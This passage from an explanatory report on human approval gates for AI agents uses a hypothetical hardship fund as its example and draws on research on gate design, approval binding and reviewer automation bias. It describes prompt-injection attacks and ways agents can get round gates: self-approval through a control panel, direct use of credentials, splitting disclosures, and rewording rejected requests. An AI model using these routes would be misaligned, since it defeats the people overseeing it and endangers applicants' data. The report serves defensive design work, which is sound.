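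An agent that answers the fund's email has all three properties by default. Anyone can write to the inbox, the agent reads case files to answer questions, and it sends the replies. The fund could remove the first property by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, but new applicants would get no answer. It could remove the second by keeping the agent away from private data, but the agent couldn't tell applicants how their applications were going. The practical choice is to remove the third by having the agent draft each reply and a person check the recipient and contents before it is sent.

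A gate on the "send" button does not cover every way data can leave. The AEPD's list of automatic actions for an email agent also includes changing its long-term memory and copying sensitive information to other places in the organisation. Web browsing can also leak data. If a hidden instruction makes the agent open a web address that contains an applicant's account number, the website's owner can read the number in the visitor log. The travel assistant in Meta's example may therefore open only addresses from trusted sources, and not any that it has written itself.

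An agent can sometimes work without a gate under the rule by changing its configuration partway through a session. The fund's agent could look up current heating prices on the open web while it has no access to case files, then lose its outside connection before it opens the applicant's file. It must not regain that connection afterwards, because an instruction it had picked up on the web could make it send out the file's contents.

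Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The email to the landlord involved no attacker. An agent that reads only messages from the fund's own staff satisfies the rule but could still send the bank statements to the wrong Sam. The AEPD treats the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity. Data protection adds other concerns, such as whether the data are accurate, whether the agent needs them, and whether they concern a child.

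### Why the recipient matters

Whether a disclosure is proper depends heavily on who receives it. A patient's diagnosis of depression may go to their doctor but should not normally go to their employer, although it is equally sensitive in both cases. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Under this theory, a disclosure respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information.

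The theory usually describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor needs the diagnosis for treatment and owes the patient confidentiality. An employer has power over the patient's pay and promotion, and the patient did not share the diagnosis to inform those decisions. If the patient asks the doctor to write to the employer to arrange shorter hours, the terms change and the disclosure becomes proper.

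A filter that searches for sensitive words can't make this distinction. It would stop the letter to the doctor because it mentions depression, but let through a note telling the employer that the patient is at a particular clinic every Thursday. To decide whether an email should wait, the fund's software must check where the data came from, what the applicant was told about how it would be used, and who will receive it.

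Sharing even ordinary contact details can cause harm. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, investigated three domestic workers who had given their employers' names, home addresses and phone numbers to lenders when applying for loans. The workers had good reason to know these details, which were not secret. But after the workers defaulted, lenders contacted the employers about the debts, and one threatened to send a debt collector to an employer's home. The PCPD found that all three workers had used the data for a new purpose without consent, and sent them warning letters. An agent that fills in forms could make the same mistake with any address it finds in its user's mailbox.

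People do not always agree about the norms. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge messages that AI agents had written in invented scenarios. Two people judging the same message agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which agents leaked, and the judges could not see the documents behind each message, so officers with a full file might agree more often. Still, two careful officers at the fund will sometimes disagree about the same email. The fund should write down who may receive what, so that the decision does not depend on who is on duty.

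### Whose decision is it?

The person at a gate may have the authority to click "approve" but no right to permit the agent's action. This problem is most serious with private messages. A user can let an agent read and use their own calendar, but their mailbox also contains other people's private information, such as a friend's account of a divorce or a cousin's test results.

The Irish Data Protection Commission announced on 4 December 2026 that it had secured commitments from several technology companies not to train AI models on private messages obtained through users' agents. The companies had planned this training, and the Commission told them that it seriously intrudes on both users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. The user's decision to connect the mailbox was not enough to make the training acceptable.

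The statement covers only model training. It does not settle whether an agent may read a friend's email to draft a reply, and the regulator is still assessing other uses of agents. But the regulator's concern that correspondents do not know about the agent applies even if the provider does not train on their messages.

Under contextual integrity, a user's authority over a message might extend only to uses the sender would expect. Someone who writes to a friend expects the friend to read the message, answer it and perhaps note a date in a calendar, so the user can reasonably approve an agent's help with those tasks. The sender would not expect the agent to forward their medical news to a colleague or build a profile of them from ten years of messages, so the user should ask the sender first.

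The PCPD's guidance takes a similar position, and its recommendation applies to individuals who use agents as well as to organisations. Hong Kong law generally forbids using personal data for a new purpose without the consent of the person concerned. But Hong Kong law and the GDPR both exempt purely personal or household activities, so someone who uses an agent only to manage their own private mail may have no such legal duty under either law. The company that provides the agent can't rely on those exemptions for its own use of the data.

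At the fund, the right person to ask depends on the action. A caseworker can approve opening an earlier application, and the grants officer can approve a payment. Neither can accept a website's terms for the applicant, or consent for the applicant's partner to sharing the partner's wage details with a credit agency. The applicant doesn't have to approve every step, because data protection law often lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has another lawful basis, and the fund has to read an application to assess it. But where the law or a promise to the applicant requires consent, the gate should send the question to the applicant.

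The AEPD suggests that two people check the results of processes that greatly affect people's rights. The fund might require this before it gives an applicant's new address to someone who claims to be a relative. A second officer can catch what the first one missed, but the officers' approval doesn't replace the applicant's consent.

### When is a review worth its cost?

For the gates that remain optional, an organisation can compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost. A review pays for itself when

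p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent has made an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss the error would cause and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose the fund's agent gets 1% of payments wrong, each wrong payment costs £2,000, and an officer's check costs £4. If the officer catches half of the errors, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £10, which is £6 more than it costs. If the officer catches only one error in ten, each check saves an average of £2, which is £2 less than it costs.

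With these figures, the review breaks even when the officer catches 20% of the errors. The fund probably knows what an officer's time costs but is much less likely to know what share of errors the officer catches, so whether the review is worthwhile can depend on the least certain figure. That share may also fall at every gate if the fund doubles the number of gates without hiring anyone, because each officer would have less time per case.

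The same calculation shows why some actions need only a notification. If a document in the wrong folder costs £5 to correct and the agent misfiles 1% of documents, even a perfect reviewer would save only 5p per document, which is less than it costs to have an officer check one.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. An officer who wrongly stops a correct payment may leave a family without heating for another week, and the fund should count that harm against the review. The formula also uses an average error rate, which can hide large differences between people. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of payslips overall but 8% of handwritten ones. If an officer catches one error in ten, the fund would drop the review based on the average rate, even though each check of a handwritten payslip would save £16. Applicants with casual jobs would then be affected by most of the errors. The fund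 can avoid this by doing the calculation separately for each kind of document.

Even with better figures, this kind of calculation is unsuitable for decisions about people's rights. The loss falls on the data subject, and the organisation doing the calculation may bear little of it. If the fund discloses an applicant's address, it might spend £50 on an apology and paperwork, while an applicant hiding from a violent former partner could be in physical danger. The AEPD asks organisations to consider consequences outside the organisation, but the fund can't put a sensible price on that applicant's safety. If it picked one anyway, enough small savings on other people's cases could still outweigh it.

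Some rights apply even when the agent is right. If the agent never made an error, p would be zero and every review would be worth zero under the formula. But a UK applicant refused a significant grant by software alone could still require a person to look at the case.

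## How is a gate built into an agent's workflow?

A gate is ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools and holds an action until a reviewer approves it. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "ask before you email anyone new", is not a substitute, because the agent can misread it, lose track of it in a long task or follow a different instruction hidden in a document such as a payslip.

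Some products still rely on such instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Fourteen of the products let people write rules for the agent, and in five of those products, the rules depended on the model to comply.

### From a proposed email to a sent one

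Suppose the hardship fund requires approval before its agent sends an applicant's documents to a new recipient, and the agent is about to email the bank statements to the wrong Sam, the landlord. The agent writes a tool call containing the landlord's email address, the message and the attachments, but nothing has been sent yet.

Software outside the model then checks the call against the fund's policy. If the agent describes the message as internal, the software ignores that description and checks the address. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules in a fixed order: first block whatever a deny rule covers, then allow whatever an allow rule covers, and send everything else to a person. If the fund forgot to write a rule for an action, an officer will still see the action before it happens.

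Some agents write a short program that makes several tool calls. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the program before running it and pauses if it finds a sensitive tool. But the scan may detect that a program sends email without identifying the recipient, because the program may look up the address while it runs. The fund should therefore check again at the email tool, once the program has supplied the address.

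If the call has to wait, the software saves it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the saved copy holds the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The software sends a request to the designated approver and pauses that task. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, so one unanswered request needn't hold up forty applications. At the fund, the saved copy would include bank statements, so it would need a deletion date and the same access limits as the original file.

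The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it or ask for more information. In this case the officer sees a stranger's address where their own should be and corrects it. The software records the decision and what the officer saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which proposes a way to enforce human approvals, warns that the log of an outside approval system may preserve the outcome but not the evidence the person reviewed. If the screen had shown the landlord's address under the officer's job title, the fund would need a copy of that screen to find out why the officer approved the call.

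If the reviewer approves the call, the software reloads the saved call and runs it. If the reviewer rejects it, the software gives the agent the reason, and the agent can tell the caseworker or try another approach. The fund should limit repeated requests, since an agent that rewords a rejected email ten times may eventually get it approved by an officer who is in a hurry.

In pseudocode, the process looks like this:

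```
handle(call, run):
    verdict = policy.check(call, run.history)
    if verdict == DENY:   return refuse(call)
    if verdict == ALLOW:  return execute(call)

    request = save(call, evidence, run.state, expiry_time)
    repeat:
        answer = wait_for_reviewer(request)   # verified reviewers only;
        record(request, answer)               # TIMEOUT at expiry
        if answer == ASK: add_evidence(request)
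    until answer != ASK

    if answer == EDIT:
        return handle(answer.new_call, run)
    if answer == APPROVE and unused(request):
        mark_used(request)
        return execute(request.call)          # the saved call, unchanged
    return refuse(call)
```

An edited call starts again at the policy check because the edit may introduce a new problem, such as another wrong address. The last line blocks the call after a rejection, a timeout or any answer the software doesn't recognise.

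### Keeping the agent away from the controls

A gate fails if the agent can reach the tool by another route. The main example in *Guarded Commits* is an agent that proposes changes to a software project and needs a person's approval before merging them. If the agent holds the credential for merging, it can call the merge service directly and skip the approval. So only the software that checks for approval should have that credential. At the fund, this software would hold the passwords for email and payments. The agent also shouldn't have a browser logged in to the fund's webmail, because it could send email from there without approval.

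The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files with a person's help. When the researchers switched off its safeguards, hidden instructions on a web page got the agent to log in to its own control panel and approve its actions. The fund's officers should approve requests in a system the agent can't log in to. They could also confirm large payments with something the agent can't use, such as a physical security key.

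When an action needs the applicant's own consent and a message says that the applicant has agreed, the fund should confirm this with the applicant, using contact details it already holds rather than those in the message. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) found that simulated agents protected private data better when they verified who had sent a message and, where necessary, confirmed consent directly with the data subject.

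### Approving one exact action

An approval to send a message should cover the exact recipient, text and attachments. If an officer approves sending March's bank statement to a debt adviser, that approval does not cover sending April's statement, or sending March's to anyone else. Just before sending, the software should check that the recipient, text and attachments have not changed.

Many of the frameworks developers use to build agents don't ensure this by default. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of the frameworks' approval features, could measure this property in eight cases. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. Microsoft's AutoGen, for example, runs exactly the code the person approved. The audit also cites a report that several versions of another framework, Agno's AgentOS, allowed a different action to replace the approved one. These results describe the frameworks'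 standard features, and developers can add their own protection to the agents they build.

An approval should also work only once. In five of the audit's cases, one approval could trigger an action twice if somebody returned the run to an earlier state and resumed it. If the fund's system crashed just after a £600 payment and restarted from a saved copy, it could pay the £600 again.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, uses single-use permits to prevent repeats. The software uses up a permit before it calls the tool, and the permit stays used even if the call fails. The officer then has to approve a failed email again, which is inconvenient, but an error message doesn't prove that the email was never sent. The fund would also have to keep its list of used permits outside the saved run, or restoring the run would restore the permit too.

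An approval can become out of date before the software acts on it. Suppose an officer approves a letter to an applicant on Friday, and over the weekend the applicant leaves home to escape a violent partner. If the letter goes to the old address on Monday, it may reach the partner. Giving approvals a short expiry time reduces this risk, and the software should also check for a new address before it sends anything.

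If nobody answers a request in time, the action should not go ahead. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, queues uncertain calls, blocks a call if the user rejects it or the time limit passes, and logs both events. At the fund, though, a blocked call must not lead to an applicant being refused, so a case that no officer has answered should stay open and pass to another officer.

An agent can also get around a limit on large disclosures if the software checks each call separately. Suppose the fund lets its agent send a debt adviser up to five bank transactions without review. The agent could send forty transactions in eight emails, perhaps because of a hidden instruction or because it split a long table into parts. *Agenra* sets quotas for a whole task, which would catch this. But an agent could still spread the emails over several tasks, so the fund should keep a running total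 for each applicant and recipient. When the total passes the limit, the officer should see everything the agent has sent so far, as well as the latest five transactions.

### Rules, risk judgements and past preferences

The policy check has to identify which calls to hold. It can apply fixed rules, have a model judge the risk, or predict a person's answer from their earlier decisions.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that uses fixed rules to control an agent's use of tools. Each tool carries labels for what it does, how much harm it could cause, and whether its results contain personal data or come from an unverified source. SEAgent records how information moves between tools during a task. One of its rules blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Because the rule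 applies even if the agent read the data ten steps earlier, it can block an email that looks harmless by itself.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection attacks, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues wrote SEAgent's rules with these kinds of attack in mind, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle a new kind.

The email rule also ignores who the recipient is. An operator can refine it with a list of trusted addresses or have SEAgent prompt the user instead of refusing. The prompt defaults to "Disallow". However, SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, which is a risky default for an organisation that holds other people's bank statements.

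A language model can judge some of the actions that fixed rules don't settle. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model judges whether the proposed click needs the user's approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attack scenarios against the default version, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. That version also kept the agent away from the user's files and logged-in accounts, so the result doesn't measure the model's judgment of risk alone. In a separate study, 12 people used the system for an hour. Several wanted to approve payments, but six thought adding an item to a shopping basket didn't need their approval. Four wanted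 a third option besides approving or refusing.

The researchers also tested whether help from a user made the agent more accurate. On 162 tasks from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, the agent completed 30.3% alone. It completed 51.9% when a second model played a user who had notes on how to solve each task. The agent asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18%. When the simulated user had a stronger model but no notes, the agent completed 42.6%.

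The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current agent would probably do better alone. The result still suggests that asking a well-informed person a few questions can help an agent a lot. The test didn't measure whether the agent stops before a harmful action, which a gate requires.

The third approach reuses a person's earlier decisions. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, built ARIEL, a system that answers a new request to share data only if the answer follows from the user's earlier decisions. Otherwise, it escalates the request to the user.

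ARIEL describes each request by the type of data, whom the data are about, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or conditions. From the user's past answers and general social norms, a language model ranks the possible values, for example from the least to the most sensitive data and from the most to the least trusted recipient. ARIEL then looks for past requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect, and applies two rules:

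- if the user approved the past request and the new one ranks no higher in sensitivity or risk, approve it;
- if the user refused the past request and the new one ranks no lower, refuse it.

For example, a user who let a bank have their full US Social Security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. If past requests support different decisions, ARIEL follows the majority. It escalates the request if there is a tie or no suitable precedent.

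Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on surveys about smart-home assistants (500 people) and student records (302 people). They gave ARIEL 60 of each person's answers and had it predict 10 others. Using GPT-5, ARIEL escalated 24% of the smart-home requests (1,190 of 5,000) and 47% of the student requests (1,417 of 3,020).

ARIEL's approvals were measured with an F1 score, which combines the share of its approvals that were correct with the share of the person's approvals that it found. On the student requests it decided, ARIEL scored 84.8 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 74.4 when given the same past answers and allowed to say it was unsure, so ARIEL closed 40.6% of the gap between GPT-5 and a perfect score.

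But the two scores cover different requests. GPT-5 answered nearly all requests, while ARIEL left almost half to the user. On the requests ARIEL decided, GPT-5 scored 82.0 even without the option to say it was unsure. Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore came from recognising which requests to escalate. That is useful for a gate, but with student records the user would still have to answer almost half the requests.

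Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors and traced ten to a wrong ranking, five to a value the model placed at the wrong level, and five to contradictions in the person's own answers. Survey answers may also differ from what people decide when a real agent is about to share their data. The researchers assumed in their tests that every request was honest, so ARIEL would need other protection against fraud.

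For the hardship fund, fixed rules should determine which actions always stop at a gate, because staff can read and test them. A model could add a gate when it detects something odd, such as a letter about rent arrears addressed to the applicant's employer, but it shouldn't be able to remove one that a rule requires. Learned preferences suit a personal assistant that handles its user's own data, but not the fund, because an officer's past approvals show what the officer tends to accept, not what each applicant would want.

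### How existing products ask for approval

Fifteen of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues reviewed can pause for a person's approval while the agent is working. The products differ widely in what they ask and how much they show, as these four examples from the review illustrate:

| Product | What the person approves | How finely | Trigger | Options | Information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
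| Claude Code | A command or file change | Each command | Asks by default; users can set their own rules | Allow, deny or always allow | The raw command, or a comparison of the old and new file |
| ChatGPT Actions | A call to an outside service | Each tool call | Every such call | Allow or deny | Almost none |
| Devin | A plan, then the finished code | Two checkpoints | Reaching a checkpoint | Approve, with comments or changes | An outline of the plan, then the changes to the code |
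| Microsoft Agent Framework | A stage of the work | Each checkpoint | Can include low confidence on the agent's part | Approve, with comments or changes | The action and why it may be risky |

Wang and colleagues worked from public documents, and companies change these products often, so the details may be out of date. Many of the products are coding tools for programmers, who may understand a raw command, but a grants officer needs to see the recipient's name, the letter and the attachments.

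Most approval requests show a single command with little context. The most informative displays, such as plan outlines and file comparisons, accompany the less common kinds of approval. Many products offer an "always allow" option to reduce the number of requests, and with it the risk that people stop reading them, but only two of the 21 gave users any way to narrow the agent's permissions again.

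Other products let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and require it to ask for approval only when it needs to go outside. Anthropic reported that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox protects a programmer's computer well, but it would give the fund less protection because the applicants' files would have to be inside the sandbox for the agent to use them. The agent could therefore open the wrong person's file without triggering a request.

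Wang and colleagues prefer RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when it rates the risk as high. In its developers' tests, it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

### Before access, before the decision or before the action

A gate before data access is the only one that can keep information from the agent. If an officer refuses to let the agent open a neighbour's file, the agent can't draw conclusions from that file, copy it into a log or mention it in a letter. But the officer has to decide before anyone knows whether the file would have helped, so the request should explain why the agent needs it. Magentic-UI similarly shows the user the exact address, the page title and the reason for the visit when the agent requests a website outside an approved list.

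An access gate can't prevent mistakes with files that the agent is allowed to read. If the agent misreads a payslip and recommends a refusal, a gate before the decision lets the officer check the payslip and change the outcome. The officer can also stop a guess about the applicant's health from entering the record.

Approving a plan at the start doesn't replace this gate. Magentic-UI shows users a plan before the agent begins, but its developers found that the agent often did more within a step than the plan described. An officer who approves a plan that includes "assess the applicant's income" also can't know what the assessment will be.

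A gate before an outward action comes last, when the reviewer can see exactly what will happen. It can stop bank statements from going to another person with the same name, a payment from going to an old account, or a letter from revealing an illness to a landlord. Like the decision gate, it comes too late to keep the data from the agent. It is also a poor place to catch a wrong decision, because an officer checking the address on a refusal letter may not reopen the payslips on which the decision was based.

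The fund could put an access gate on other people's files, a decision gate on every refusal and an action gate on new recipients. Approval at one gate shouldn't count at the next, because an officer who has agreed to refuse a grant hasn't seen where the letter is going. If the recommendation and the letter are ready together, the officer can review both on one screen, as long as the software requires a separate answer for each.

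## Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

A gate can hold every payment and letter until an officer answers, but it fails if the officer approves the wrong ones. Experiments in programming, recruitment, lending and radiology suggest this happens often. Reviewers may get too many requests, defer to the machine, or lack the time, information or authority to do the job, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

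The most direct figures on agents come from Anthropic's 2026 test of its programming agent, Claude Code. According to the software vendor Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). A classifier, a separate model that judges each command, blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers that August. The testers were also judging computer commands, which go wrong in different ways from letters about people. But if the hardship fund's officers did as badly, the earlier figures imply that checking a payment would cost £4 and save an average of only £2.72.

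### What an approval rate can't show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Earlier in 2026 the figure was 93%, as the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported in *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too, so the high approval rate does not mean that nobody reads them. The rate may have risen because the agent improved or because its users became less attentive.

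Suppose three officers each review 1,000 of an agent's recommendations and approve 970 of them:

| Officer and agent | Wrong recommendations | Errors stopped | Correct cases stopped | Approval rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer, accurate agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Hurried officer, less accurate agent | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 70 |
| Officer who refuses at random, less accurate agent | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97% | 97 |

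These officers have the same approval rate, but the number of errors they let through ranges from none to 97. To tell them apart, the fund would need to know how often each officer stops a wrong recommendation and how often each stops a correct one.

The same problem affects a well-known statistic from Spain, where police use software called Viogén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that officers followed the software's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the statistic to ask whether officers exercise independent judgement, but doesn't answer the question.

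### Too many requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Hyrax reports test results that fit this description, with testers blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's blocking rate stayed the same throughout.

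Part of the fall could come from growing trust in the agent rather than tiredness, since an officer who has just seen fifty harmless commands has some reason to expect another. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because a break would help a tired officer but not one who has stopped expecting errors.

Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible, but a programmer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a mistake. The difference still suggests that people engage more with a request that describes a meaningful piece of work. An officer might likewise give more thought to "refuse this family's rent money because their income is too high" than to twelve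 separate requests to open, copy and compare documents.

Too many requests can also lead people to remove the gate. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission request, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

### Deference to the machine

A rested reviewer with a single case can still follow bad advice from an AI system, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. According to the EDPS, their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

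In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Four were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

Participants did the first round without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that treated the groups equally, showed a racial preference about as strong as that found in real models, or recommended candidates of only one race.

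For high-status jobs, participants working without advice chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. With the more realistic bias, the system favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. In some rounds, even participants who later rated the recommendations as poor shifted heavily towards the candidates the system favoured.

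The participants were paid online volunteers rather than professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not do detectably better. A more serious limitation is that the four main candidates were about equally good. Someone with four minutes and no strong reason to prefer one candidate might reasonably use the recommendation to break the tie, without passing over a better one. The experiment therefore shows how easily advice steers close decisions, but not whether people would choose obviously worse candidates because software recommended them.

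Professionals in Europe were harder to influence. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had already solved sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well at the sums or repaid more.

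One group decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

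The models influenced each choice only weakly but still changed the overall pattern. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, and participants sometimes overrode it to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove good review either.

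The two recruitment experiments produced different results on how closely people follow a machine. One possible reason is that Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants what they valued in an applicant before showing them any advice, and paid them according to the result. But in both experiments, reviewers failed to cancel out the machine's bias. The Joint Research Centre's own account, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

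Human decision gates are poorly suited to catching this kind of error. A recruiter who picks one of two equally good candidates has made a defensible choice, and the bias appears only when someone adds up hundreds of choices. The fund's officers could likewise approve every refusal for a plausible reason and still refuse one group of applicants too often, so someone has to check the totals as well as the individual cases.

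Showing reviewers the machine's reasons doesn't reliably help them catch its mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation, so the fund's officers need to see the payslip itself beside the agent's account of it.

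### Too little time, information or authority

Some reviewers could spot an error but can't correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were officially allowed to override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

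*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives more detail about the Polish software. A trainer who had helped design it told staff not to correct its results, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overrode the software. An auditor who looked only at the override rate might have concluded that the software was accurate.

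Targets can have a similar effect. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS says that many processed them without proper review, partly because managers rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Training them about automation bias would have done little, because they were doing what their managers wanted.

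Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of their participants, professionals who put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but reviewers have little chance to improve if they never learn how earlier cases turned out.

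A reviewer may lack information simply because the request is unreadable. The software writer Hightower (2026) describes being asked to approve an eight-line command that looks like "line noise". At the fund, a request that showed only an account number and an amount would put an officer in the same position. The officer would have the authority to refuse the payment but no way to know it was going to the wrong person.

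### Conditions for an effective review

Under the AEPD's conditions for real human intervention, set out earlier, the reviewer needs more than information about the applicant. They may also need to know how the organisation collected the data, what the agent left out and what the consequences of the decision would be.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns similar conditions into controls that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Completing the checklist doesn't establish that an institution complies with the law. The table matches the checklist's controls to the AEPD's conditions.

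| AEPD condition | At the hardship fund | Controls in the EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The officer can change a recommendation and stop the agent | A written power to override; a formal power to halt the whole system |
| Competence | The officer can assess a payslip and knows where the agent tends to go wrong | Training with known failures; regular tests of decisions made without the system |
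| Independence | Nobody pushes the officer to refuse more people or work faster | Protection from reprisals for halting the system |
| Diligence | The officer reads the documents before approving | Planted anomalies; rotation between tasks |
| Means | The officer can see the evidence and obtain missing facts | Plain-language reasons; decisions traceable to their grounds; override buttons that are easy to reach |
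| Time | The officer can finish each case properly | A maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during review; breaks after demanding decisions |

The Dutch regulator published the final version of its tool on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. The tool offers questions and examples about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to a Dutch government notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates. The regulator's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), also warns that time pressure or an unclear system can change the outcome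 of a decision.

The consultation draft rightly treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. If one officer overrides 10% of recommendations and a colleague with similar cases overrides none, the fund should look at their files before deciding which of them is reviewing badly. The draft also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. Officers who have to justify every override, but never an approval, will learn to approve recommendations rather than question them.

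These documents mostly record what regulators think should work. The AEPD's conditions are sensible, and the Polish and Australian cases show what can happen without them, but neither case shows how much any single condition improves a review.

### How well do the remedies work?

Anthropic's test gives some support for sending reviewers fewer requests, since people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the test compared early and late requests within a session, so it did not establish that people who receive half as many requests catch more errors. The earlier finding that a sandbox cut requests by 84% does not establish this either, because it measured the number of interruptions and not the quality of the remaining reviews.

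The fund could use a classifier to filter requests, as Anthropic does, but the 89% figure would not apply to the fund's requests. Any competent reader can see that a command to delete a hard drive is dangerous, but a classifier would rate an email to Sam as harmless if it had no information that there are two Sams. Even in Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The fund should therefore use a classifier to pick out cases for closer attention, and a person should still answer every request that the law or the fund's rules reserve for a person.

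Another remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the recommendation. At the fund, the officer would read the application, record "grant" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then see what the agent recommended. If the two differed, the officer would look again before deciding. The EDPS says this order can reduce automation bias and that some radiology workflows already encourage it. The EDPS also advises auditors to check which order works better in each organisation.

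The résumé experiment offers indirect support. Participants chose evenly between the groups when they worked alone, but followed biased advice once they saw it. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether recording a choice first would have protected them, and an officer might still abandon a sound judgement after seeing a confident recommendation. The fund would at least have a record of what the officer thought beforehand. But the officer has to read the whole file, which uses up much of the time the agent saved, so the fund could reserve this method for refusals and a random sample of grants.

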